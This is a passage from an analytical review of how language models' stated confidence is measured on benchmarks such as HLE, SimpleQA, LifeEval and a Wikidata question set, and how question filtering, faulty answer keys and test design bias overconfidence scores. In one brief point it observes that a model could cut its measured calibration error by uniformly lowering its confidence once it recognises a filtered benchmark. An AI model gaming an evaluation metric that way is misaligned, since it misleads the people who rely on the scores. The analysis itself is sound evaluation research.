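The table combines the results in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, with later results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is the calibration error the model would have if its stated confidence were 100% on every answer.

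| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
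| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | No | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The first five models were tested for the benchmark's release, and all had calibration errors above 70. The comparison between o1 and DeepSeek R1 fits the prediction about filtering models. Their accuracy was almost the same, but o1, which was one of the models used to filter the questions, had a calibration error 10 points higher. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially as R1 answered only the questions without images and the two models were trained differently.

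A better test would compare the same models before and after filtering, as Phang and colleagues did. HLE has no unfiltered version, but the number of attempts allows a rough estimate of the filter's possible effect. Suppose o1 had been 93% confident on all 70,000 attempts, and right on all 57,000 that failed the filter and 8% of the 13,000 that passed. Its overall accuracy would be 83%, and its overconfidence score would be +10 instead of +85. On these assumptions, filtering could account for up to 75 of the 85 points. The true share is probably smaller, because a question failed the filter if any of the models solved it, and that model was often not o1.

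Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy on HLE is partly by design. They attribute the filtering models' few right answers to randomness, since a model that misses a question once may get it right the next time. When asked again, the filtering models got between 3% and 8% right, compared with 20% in the worked example, so nearly all of their errors recurred. Some of these errors may have been in subjects a model otherwise knew well, and others in subjects where it knew almost nothing. Only questions that produced the first kind of error are like the misleading city pairs that Gigerenzer and colleagues picked, and the published scores can't separate them from the rest.

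### What rising accuracy did to calibration error

On Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model in August 2025 had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. By December 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured a similar accuracy of 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

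Higher accuracy could explain much of the fall in calibration error since the first results, even if models are no better at estimating whether their answers are correct. A model that always reported 93% confidence, o1's average, would have a calibration error of about 85 at 8% accuracy and about 38 at 54.8% accuracy, slightly below the top entry's 39.

The same is true of Google's models. Calibration error fell from 88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46.4% of the questions correctly, so its error would have been only 54 if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Relative to that baseline, its confidence looks no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

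Other models did improve. The second entry on the December leaderboard was 46.5% accurate, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a calibration error of 20. Its average confidence can't have been much above 67%, because a larger gap between confidence and accuracy would have produced a larger error. The two models answered the same questions about equally well, so the 31-point difference between them has to come mainly from how they state their confidence. The choice of questions and their difficulty can't easily explain it.

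The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of dangerous model behaviour, including miscalibration on HLE. A model can improve its score on that test just by knowing more, without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

Models released after HLE have another advantage, since their developers had access to its public questions. If some of those questions entered the training data, accuracy would rise and calibration error would fall on HLE, but these improvements wouldn't carry over to new questions.

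The benchmark has also begun to change. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, which, according to Scale Labs, replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The change is meant to keep the test useful as models approach the highest score that its flawed questions allow. It is also another round of question selection, which can affect measured overconfidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 50% correct, and the maintainers replace a tenth of the questions, all ones it gets right, with ones it gets wrong. If its average confidence stays the same, its overconfidence score rises from +30 to +40. Scores on HLE-Rolling and on the original set therefore aren't a continuous record of a model's confidence.

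### SimpleQA and a weaker filter

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and each has a single answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that they wanted a harder benchmark than older ones such as TriviaQA, which had become too easy.

Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let somewhat easier questions through.

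SimpleQA's filter is much weaker than HLE's. Suppose each of four models independently has the same chance p of answering a question correctly. The question passes SimpleQA's rule with probability 1 − p⁴ and HLE's rule for short answers with probability (1 − p)⁴. If p is 50%, those probabilities are 94% and 6%. SimpleQA's rule mostly removes questions that the models reliably get right, and even when p is 90%, about a third of questions still pass.

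A filter like this can make a test harder without making any model overconfident. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and report those chances accurately. Before filtering, its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%. SimpleQA's rule keeps about 34% of the easier questions and 99% of the harder ones, so both fall to about 45%. Overconfidence appears only if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it is likely to miss.

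Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. The models were overconfident: accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

The SimpleQA paper also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, this frequency was roughly equal to accuracy. If SimpleQA consisted largely of questions on which o1-preview confidently repeats the same mistake, the frequency would have exceeded accuracy. Repeated mistakes therefore can't explain much of the model's overconfidence, which showed up in the percentages it stated but not in how often it repeated an answer. This result doesn't carry over directly to the GPT-4 models used to filter the questions, since the filter would be expected to affect them more.

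Wei and colleagues recognised that their test might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they used Anthropic's Claude models as a check.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

Because the Claude models also scored low, Wei and colleagues conclude that the questions are probably difficult for leading models in general. But those scores don't establish that the filter affected all models equally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o overall but got a larger share right of those it attempted, and without results on the unfiltered questions, nobody can tell how much the filter lowered each model's score. Confidence is also harder to compare because Claude models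 are willing to decline questions, so researchers who score only attempted questions are scoring each model on a different set.

### Filters also collect faulty questions

Filters that select questions models get wrong also tend to keep questions with a mistaken answer key, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. The tester keeps the 98 questions the model missed and the 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%. A model that answers a faulty question correctly with 95% confidence is marked wrong and looks badly overconfident.

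Phang and colleagues found signs of this in their datasets. Five people had labelled each test question in the two sentence datasets, and stronger filters selected questions on which the labellers had agreed less. The researchers couldn't tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Expert review after filtering should catch some errors, but many remained in HLE. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of its answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, cites the research organisation FutureHouse's estimate that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. It concludes that the flaws bias both accuracy and calibration.

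These errors can't explain the early results. If o1 had been right about every disputed answer, its accuracy would have risen from 8% to about 23%, and it would still have been overconfident by about 70 points. The errors matter much more for recent models. The top model in December 2026 had a calibration error of 39, and the same correction could remove more than a third of it.

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's answers more closely. A second person had to answer each question independently and agree with the first. A third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, from which Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the full set is faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) still found wrong answers, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics, and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. Cleaning removes the apparent overconfidence caused by wrong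 answer keys, but it doesn't make the set representative, and Haas and colleagues also aimed to make theirs more challenging.

### Whether a calibrated model should notice

Phan and colleagues answer the complaint that filtering makes models look bad by arguing that models that do poorly on HLE should recognise their uncertainty and report low confidence. The confidence scale starts at zero, so a model that reports 93% could have reported any lower number.

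The reply is persuasive for questions that are visibly difficult. One HLE question asks the model to translate an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and another requires knowledge of the latest research on the medieval pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. A model can identify these as harder than school arithmetic.

To see how much models adjust their confidence, Han and colleagues also tested models on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems. The accuracy of o1 fell from 96.4% on GSM8k to 8.0% on HLE, but its average confidence only fell from 100% to 93%. Under the insensitivity hypothesis, this gives a slope b of about 0.08. For the later model o3, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 20.3% and confidence fell from 84% to 55%, a slope of about 0.38.

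The reply is weaker where the filter keeps some questions and removes others that look alike. Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of chemistry question right and can't predict which ones it will miss. Its best confidence estimate is 60% for every question. If a tester keeps only the questions it consistently misses, its accuracy falls to zero and it will be overconfident by 60 points. The slopes above are also lower than they would be on unfiltered questions, because the filter lowered accuracy on HLE in ways the models couldn't detect.

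For selection to explain the whole gap, though, o1 would have to get about 93% right on unfiltered questions like those in HLE. The calculation from the 70,000 attempts suggests it would get at most 83% right, even if it could answer every question that any of the models solved. So o1 was very likely overconfident about questions of this kind even before the filter removed the ones it could answer.

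A model could also reduce its calibration error by recognising the style of a filtered benchmark and lowering its confidence on every question. Han and colleagues point out that this works on HLE because most models score so low. They compared each model's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. For o1, the calibration error was 45 with random numbers, far lower than the 83 with its stated confidence. For o3, it was 36 with random numbers and 34 with its stated confidence, a difference too small to count as evidence that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

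For similar reasons, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using calibration error to measure hallucination. Scale Labs do this when they call high calibration error and low accuracy strong evidence of hallucination. A model that invents every answer but reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

Lowering confidence across the board can make a model underconfident on ordinary questions. On GSM8k, o3 was underconfident by about 13 points, while o1 was overconfident by about 4. When Han and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3 gave no explanation, but its average confidence on GSM8k rose from 84% to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9.

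## Model tests that control difficulty or sampling

Results on filtered benchmarks don't show how well a model's confidence would match its accuracy on questions not chosen for difficulty. The Konstanz researchers tested this in people by drawing questions at random from a category their students knew. The choice of category is less obvious for a language model, which is trained on text about almost everything.

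### Possible reference classes for a model

The class that matters most to users is the set of requests they send. A random sample of requests from a chatbot's logs would weight each kind of request by how common it is, so the overconfidence score would show how far to trust the model in ordinary use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) describes a benchmark made from 400 real dialogues. Of the 800 replies examined, 251 (31.4%) contained hallucinations, most of them statements that contradicted known facts. To measure overconfidence, a researcher would also need to know how confident the model would have said it was in each reply.

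User requests are also difficult to score. A request to draft a letter has no single right answer, and when a reply does make factual claims, someone has to check them. The requests change over time too, because people learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it, or bring harder problems as models improve, so a score from one year's requests may not hold for the next year's.

A domain is easier to work with when researchers can list all its members. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata lists that include 118 chemical elements and 196 countries in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. The countries make 19,110 pairs, few enough to ask a model about every one. Hoffrage and Hertwig recommended small, complete classes like this because the researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off. Researchers also have a ready answer key and can compare a hard domain with an easy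 one, the comparison that best separates the artifact and insensitivity hypotheses. However, a result about countries may not carry over to medical questions.

The training text is the reference class closest to Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, which predicts that confidence will be accurate where the judge learned its cues. But developers rarely publish this text, and a random passage from it isn't a question. Training also rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, so the theory most naturally applies to the probabilities the model computes, not to a percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. Writers also mention some cities far more often than others of the same size, so a model could learn the patterns in its training text perfectly and still misjudge pairs drawn at random from a list of the world's cities. A test based on training text could help explain why a model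 is overconfident, but it would be of little use for predicting how overconfident the model will be on a particular user's questions.

### City comparisons

Researchers have given models questions much like those in the Konstanz experiment, but for other purposes. Lehmann and colleagues had ten models compare items, for example cities by population and rivers by length, to test whether the models' answers draw on their stored knowledge. For each item, they drew two partners at random, one from the lower-valued half of the list and one from the higher-valued half. This is close to drawing pairs at random, since each half contains half of the possible partners. However, the lists themselves were selected. The 1,000 cities, for example, were those with the most popular entries.

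The models relied on cues, as Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed people do. They were more often right when the larger item was also the more popular one. The order in which the question named the two items had an even stronger influence. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position the model favoured. Unlike the presence of a football team, which a student might use as a cue, order carries no information about size.

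The models also differ from people in the theory, who turn to cues when memory fails. Lehmann and colleagues asked the models for the numbers directly, such as each city's population. Ranking the pairs by those numbers was more accurate than using the models' own comparisons, so the comparisons often didn't reflect information the models could provide. Larger models' comparisons reflected it more, especially where it was accurate.

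The researchers measured each cue's influence by building a subset in which the more popular item was the larger one exactly half the time. This is a systematic design in Brunswik's sense, since it removes the natural link between popularity and size. A model that had correctly learned how often the more popular item is larger in general would be too confident on this subset, like the person in Hertwig and Ortmann's Canberra example. The study didn't collect stated confidence, so it can't show whether this happens.

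In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 1991 sampling. They drew 50,000 pairs of cities from a world database and asked which city in each pair had more people. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, got 61.8% right. They measured its confidence as the difference between its internal scores for "A" and "B". The larger the difference, the more likely the answer was to be right, even among pairs with similar population ratios. The study doesn't report an overconfidence score.

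Readers can't infer one for stated confidence either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's output probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence isn't, and vice versa. The two can also lead to different conclusions when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If it concludes that the answer is C, the probability of "C" as the next letter is close to 100%, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Michael and colleagues had this problem when they compared the two measures in three models. Output probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

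A model's choices about which answers to withhold can suggest yet another level of confidence. In a separate task, Qwen picked which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, and was right 92.2% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues then told it to withhold any answer it judged less than 60% likely to be correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were right. This would be extreme underconfidence if Qwen was treating the 60% as a probability, but it probably wasn't, because the researchers had settled on that figure after other wordings made the model keep or withhold almost everything.

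It is also unclear which cities were included. The paper describes the class as 5,000 cities with more than a million inhabitants, which is several times the usual count, so the real cut-off may have been lower. Hoffrage's students went from slight underconfidence to overconfidence of +12 when he raised the cut-off for American cities, so anyone who adds stated confidence to this test will need to establish the actual cut-off first.

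No one appears to have repeated the 1991 experiment on a language model. A repetition would draw questions at random from a defined class, record the model's stated confidence in each answer, and compare the results with those for questions that someone had picked. The world's cities would make a good hard domain for small models. If Qwen gets 62% right on a random draw, the artifact hypothesis predicts average stated confidence of about 62%, provided that the domain counts as familiar. The trait and insensitivity hypotheses predict a higher figure.

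### Questions that people typed into Google

Web searches are a compromise between user requests and a list with an answer key. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions at random from NQ-open, a collection of real Google searches with short factual answers, and another 100 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's filtered benchmark. They asked GPT-4o for an answer and its confidence.

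On the Google questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 77.2% and it got 74% right, an overconfidence score of +3. On SimpleQA, its average confidence was 87% and it got 31% right, a score of +56. This looks like the Konstanz result, but much larger, with a score near zero on questions from ordinary life and a very high score on picked questions.

This result is open to the same objection as the Konstanz result, because the Google questions were also far easier and nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. But insensitivity to difficulty doesn't fully explain the scores. A model whose confidence didn't depend on difficulty would be about equally confident on both sets, but GPT-4o was 10 points more confident on the set where it did much worse. SimpleQA's filter may have kept questions that mislead GPT-4o in particular, since OpenAI used versions of GPT-4 to choose them. Questions about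 specific names and dates may also lead the model to report higher confidence.

With 100 questions, chance could move accuracy by about 9 points in either direction, so the +3 is compatible with anything from slight underconfidence to clear overconfidence. NQ-open is also an old public dataset, so GPT-4o may have seen many of its questions and answers in training. That would raise the model's accuracy and lower its overconfidence score.

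Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on BoolQ, a much larger set of questions that also began as Google searches. Each is a yes-or-no question that a Wikipedia passage can answer, but the researchers left out the passages. On average, the models were 92% confident and 82% correct. Ten of the eleven got more than 75% right, and nine of those ten were overconfident, by 8 to 15 points.

Nobody wrote these two-option questions to be tricky, and accuracy was above 75%. Juslin and colleagues found no study showing overconfidence in people under similar conditions, so the models seem to differ from people here. If the models' stated confidence were merely insensitive to difficulty, and overconfidence turned into underconfidence at the same point as in people, the models should have been slightly underconfident.

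The result has two weaknesses. BoolQ includes only Google searches that fitted its format, so it isn't a random sample of Google searches or of requests to chatbots. Also, people wrote its answer key after reading passages that the models didn't see. If a tenth of the key were wrong or debatable and the models had been right on those questions, the 10-point gap would disappear. But an imperfect key can't easily explain differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 86% and 85%, but o3's average confidence was 83% and Gemini's was 99%.

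### How the mix of question sets affects the average

BoolQ was one of six datasets in Michael and colleagues' study. The table gives averages across the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Question set | What the questions stand for | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no Google searches that Wikipedia can answer | 82% | 92% | +10 |
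| SciQ | Science questions written by paid contributors | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law-school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval-QA | Ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Combinations of age, sex and required precision | 53% | 61% | +7 |

Counting every question in the table equally gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the study's headline figures of 88% and 79%, but the gap is still 9 points. This gap depends on which question sets the researchers included and how many questions each set had. A study with only SciQ and SAT-EN would have found models underconfident.

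The score on HaluEval also depends on the ratio of true to false answers, which the researchers chose. They supplied the answers, told each model that they were its own, and asked for the probability that each was correct. A model that can't tell true answers from false ones, but knows that its own are usually right, might reasonably say 80%. Its score would be +28 with this mix and about zero if four fifths of the supplied answers had been true. Still, some models could evidently detect the false answers or recognise the risk of them, since o3's average confidence was 54%, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

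The law-school puzzles illustrate that a question's difficulty depends on the model answering it. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Those seven were all overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. Of the four stronger models, three were within 5 points of perfect calibration and o3 was underconfident by 15 points.

### LifeEval

Ordinary hard and easy question sets also differ in subject and format, so a researcher who finds more overconfidence on the hard set can't be sure that difficulty is the cause. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, an age-at-death test, to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age that person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Two sexes, four ranges and 101 starting ages make 808 questions. All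 eleven models gave usable answers to 751 of them.

The researchers scored each guess with official US life tables, which give the probability q that someone who reaches a certain age dies at that age. If the model guesses age k and the range is r years, the true probability of success is

P = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S(i) × q(i),

where S(i) is the chance of surviving from the starting age to age i. Suppose a man has reached 100, and the chances of dying at 100, 101 and 102 are 35%, 38% and 40%. A guess of 101, to within one year, is right with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.38 + 0.65 × 0.62 × 0.40, or about 76%. For a newborn, the same one-year range would catch only a small share of possible lifespans. The difficulty of a question is therefore known before any model answers it.

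When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, for an overconfidence score of +25. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, for a score of −12. The models were less confident on the harder questions, but their confidence fell by 46 points while the true probability fell by 82.

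The averages hide large differences between models. The last two columns of the table are estimates for questions where the best possible guess has a 10% or a 90% chance of being right. These estimates assume that overconfidence rises linearly with difficulty, at the slope Michael and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Score | Confidence | Overconfidence score | At a 10% chance | At a 90% chance |
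|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | +27 | +73 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | +5 | +33 | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | +10 | +19 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | −1 | +7 | −7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0 | +4 | −3 |

The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged a score of 54.2% and confidence of 53.5%, for an overconfidence score of −1. The other six, which the researchers call chat models, averaged a score of 52.8% and confidence of 66.5%, for an overconfidence score of +14.

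Neither the choice of questions nor their difficulty can explain this difference, because both groups answered the same questions and did about equally well. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scores 27 points apart, but their scores should have been similar if the questions alone produced overconfidence.

The choice of questions still affects how large the difference looks. By the estimates in the table, Haiku is 69 points more overconfident than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hardest questions, but both are slightly underconfident on the easiest ones, so a test made up of easy questions would have missed this difference. Unlike Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusts its confidence to difficulty fairly well, but that confidence is somewhat too high throughout.

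The models could score equally without having equal knowledge, because guessing an age at death is easy. A number around the usual lifespan is nearly the best answer for most starting ages. The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8% on average, and all but the smallest model came within 4 points of that. To state the right confidence, a model also has to know how widely lifespans vary. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from not knowing this spread rather than from a general tendency to sound sure.

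Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check each model's reasoning for signs of this. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, so these three may be well calibrated partly because they memorised the figures. It found strong signs in only one answer from Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the 692 questions where Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of knowing the tables, its confidence was 52.7% and its score was 54.3%. So a model can be well calibrated on this task without having memorised the tables, although the judge was also one of the tested models and could see only the reasoning that the models wrote down.

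LifeEval controls difficulty, but its questions aren't a sample of any natural domain. It includes every combination on a grid, so a question about a 97-year-old to within one year counts as much as one about a 30-year-old to within ten. The overall score of +7 therefore depends on the four ranges the researchers chose. If each range makes up about a quarter of the questions, leaving out the one-year range would lower the score to about +1, and leaving out the 20-year range instead would raise it to about +13. LifeEval reliably shows how confidence changes with difficulty and how models compare on the same questions, but its overall score is weak evidence about overconfidence in general.

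Michael and colleagues accept that the task is idiosyncratic and may not generalise. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how well today's leading models would do.

### Difficulty in exam questions

Xu and colleagues looked for the same insensitivity in science exams. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were studying for a PhD. The questions represent what examiners and experts write for exams at each level, not what students or scientists ask.

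The levels were only a rough guide to difficulty for the models. GPT-4o got 95.7% of the college biology questions right but 72.0% of the high-school physics ones. Its accuracy was highest in college biology and lowest in expert chemistry, where it got 35.0% right. Its calibration error was 4.0 points in college biology and 48.5 in expert chemistry. The paper's table doesn't give average confidence, but average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at least 91.7% in college biology and at most 83.5% in expert chemistry. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence in expert chemistry, its average there was about 83.5%, which means its confidence fell by 8 to 16 points between the two groups while its accuracy fell by 61.

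The researchers then separated the two tasks. In one prompt, they showed a model ten questions and had it estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. In another, they had it answer the questions. Averaged over the nine groups, calibration error fell from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet. (The paper swaps the two models' averages.) The improvement came on hard questions. On college biology, where Claude had been well calibrated, its error rose from 4 to 17 points.

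This resembles the Konstanz students' estimates of their totals, which were about right on the hard quiz and too low on the easier city questions. As with the students, estimating a total is a separate judgment, so the lower error doesn't show that the models had become better at judging single answers. But GPT-4o's estimates with this method did reflect the greater difficulty of SimpleQA. It estimated that it would get 75% of the Google questions right and 25% of the SimpleQA ones, and its actual scores were 74% and 36%. So the questions did contain some indication of their difficulty, which the model failed to use when it gave its confidence along with an answer. By that standard, part of its insensitivity to difficulty is a defect and not just a result of limited knowledge.

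### Picked questions without overconfidence

ConfidenceBench is the opposite of a random sample. Its first author wrote all 200 questions to expose particular weaknesses, so they do not represent any wider population of questions. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and fifty require exact recall of a word from a well-known book. The last fifty are about facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

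Picking questions for their difficulty was not enough to make every model overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right and was underconfident on all four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55% right and was severely overconfident on the physical and word-recall questions. Calibration also differed between models with similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% right, but their calibration errors were 10 and 20 points, respectively.

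These questions are difficult by design, but nobody chose them because a particular model had got them wrong. This may be why some models avoided overconfidence on them. A model can detect that it can't recall the fifth word of a chapter, but adversarial filtering also selects questions where the model can't detect its mistake.

The kiosk-type questions show that a tester's choices can also create apparent underconfidence. The best models reported about 25% confidence, which is right if all four options are equally likely, but they were correct much more often than that. The options may have contained clues, since some colours are more common for a kiosk than others. A model that used those clues to choose an answer but still reported 25% would look underconfident, even though that was a sensible report about something it couldn't know. The one person who took the test got 28% of these questions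 right, so the clues can't have been obvious.

### Models and people on the same questions

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used a computer program to build questions, which takes much of the choice away from the tester. The program combined Wikidata facts from ten popular categories using logical rules to derive new facts. For example, if something is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, then it is in Japan. The researchers removed relations that might be ambiguous, and GPT-4o turned the derived facts into 10,000 questions beginning "Is it true that". The researchers wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, so that the models would have to reason.

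The questions represent facts that can be derived from Wikidata using these rules. The researchers balanced the questions across categories and kinds of reasoning, so they aren't a random sample of such facts. No one chose questions because they were surprising or because a model had missed them.

All five models were overconfident on the full set, by 22 to 59 points. The researchers then chose 2,000 questions, checking by hand that each was unambiguous. They gave ten of these to each of several hundred people and paid them in a way that rewarded reporting their confidence honestly. The table compares the results on this subset, using scores calculated before rounding.

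| Judge | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | +24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | +33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 |

People and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on the same questions, but GPT-4o's overconfidence was 22 points higher. The people's results closely match those for the hard random samples in Juslin and colleagues' review, where accuracy was 65% and overconfidence was +5. People therefore performed as they would on a fair sample from a hard domain, rather than on a quiz full of trick questions.

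The questions could still contain traps for models. People and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence on each. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so GPT-3.5's accuracy of 35% means that something was systematically misleading it, perhaps the stilted wording that comes from joining facts by rule. Checking the questions for ambiguity also changed the results for some models. Between the full set and the checked subset, o1's accuracy rose from 73% to 81%, and its overconfidence fell from +22 to +15. GPT-3.5's stayed almost the same.

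The people also worked under different conditions from the models. They had money at stake, and unlike the models, they did not have to explain their reasoning and list the facts behind it before stating their confidence. Sun and colleagues excluded 43 of 588 participants who had reported confidence below 50% on at least half of their questions. Excluding them raised the group's average confidence by less than 2 points. This can't account for the difference between people and models, because people would have looked even less overconfident without the exclusion.

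The models' confidence was somewhat informative. When GPT-4o reported 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. At 90% confidence, it was therefore right only slightly more than half the time. People were right 81% of the time when they were certain and 54% of the time when they said 50%. People and GPT-4o differed mainly in how they reported uncertainty. People used the whole scale and chose 50% most often, while GPT-4o's ratings were nearly all close to the top.

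## Whether a model has overconfidence as a stable trait

GPT-4o was 22 points more overconfident than people who answered the same Wikidata questions about equally well. One test can't establish that overconfidence is a stable trait of the model, though a difference like this suggests it. If it is a trait, the models that are most overconfident on one set of questions should also be the most overconfident on unrelated sets. The differences between models should remain when researchers ask for confidence in another way, and they should have a cause inside the model or in its training.

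The trait hypothesis requires more than a stable ranking of models by overconfidence, because it predicts a positive score on any reasonable sample of questions. A model could be the most overconfident of ten on every test and still be underconfident on the easy tests.

### Stability in people

The ranking of people by overconfidence is fairly stable, but the amount of overconfidence isn't. Jonsson and Allwood (2003), in *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, gave 79 Swedish high-school students two parts of a university entrance test on three occasions, two weeks apart. One part tested word knowledge and the other logical and spatial reasoning. Overconfidence scores from different occasions correlated at 0.53 to 0.59 for words and 0.23 to 0.50 for reasoning. Averaged over the three occasions, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.66, so students who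 were more overconfident about words also tended to be more overconfident about reasoning.

Yet the same students were underconfident by 2 points on the word test and overconfident by 12 on the reasoning test. Their accuracy was slightly lower on the reasoning test (44% against 49%), but their confidence was higher (56% against 47%). Jonsson and Allwood suggest that working through a problem in several steps gives people more material that seems to support their answer.

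Some of this stability may come from differences in ability. Suppose every student always reports 60% confidence. A student who gets 40% right on both tests has an overconfidence score of +20 on each, and one who gets 70% right scores −10 on each. Their ranking is the same on both tests even though they are equally confident. In the Swedish data, accuracy correlated between the two parts about as strongly as confidence did. But confidence was more stable than accuracy from one occasion to the next, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same problem applies to models, so the best evidence for a trait comes from models with similar accuracy.

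### Whether models keep their order

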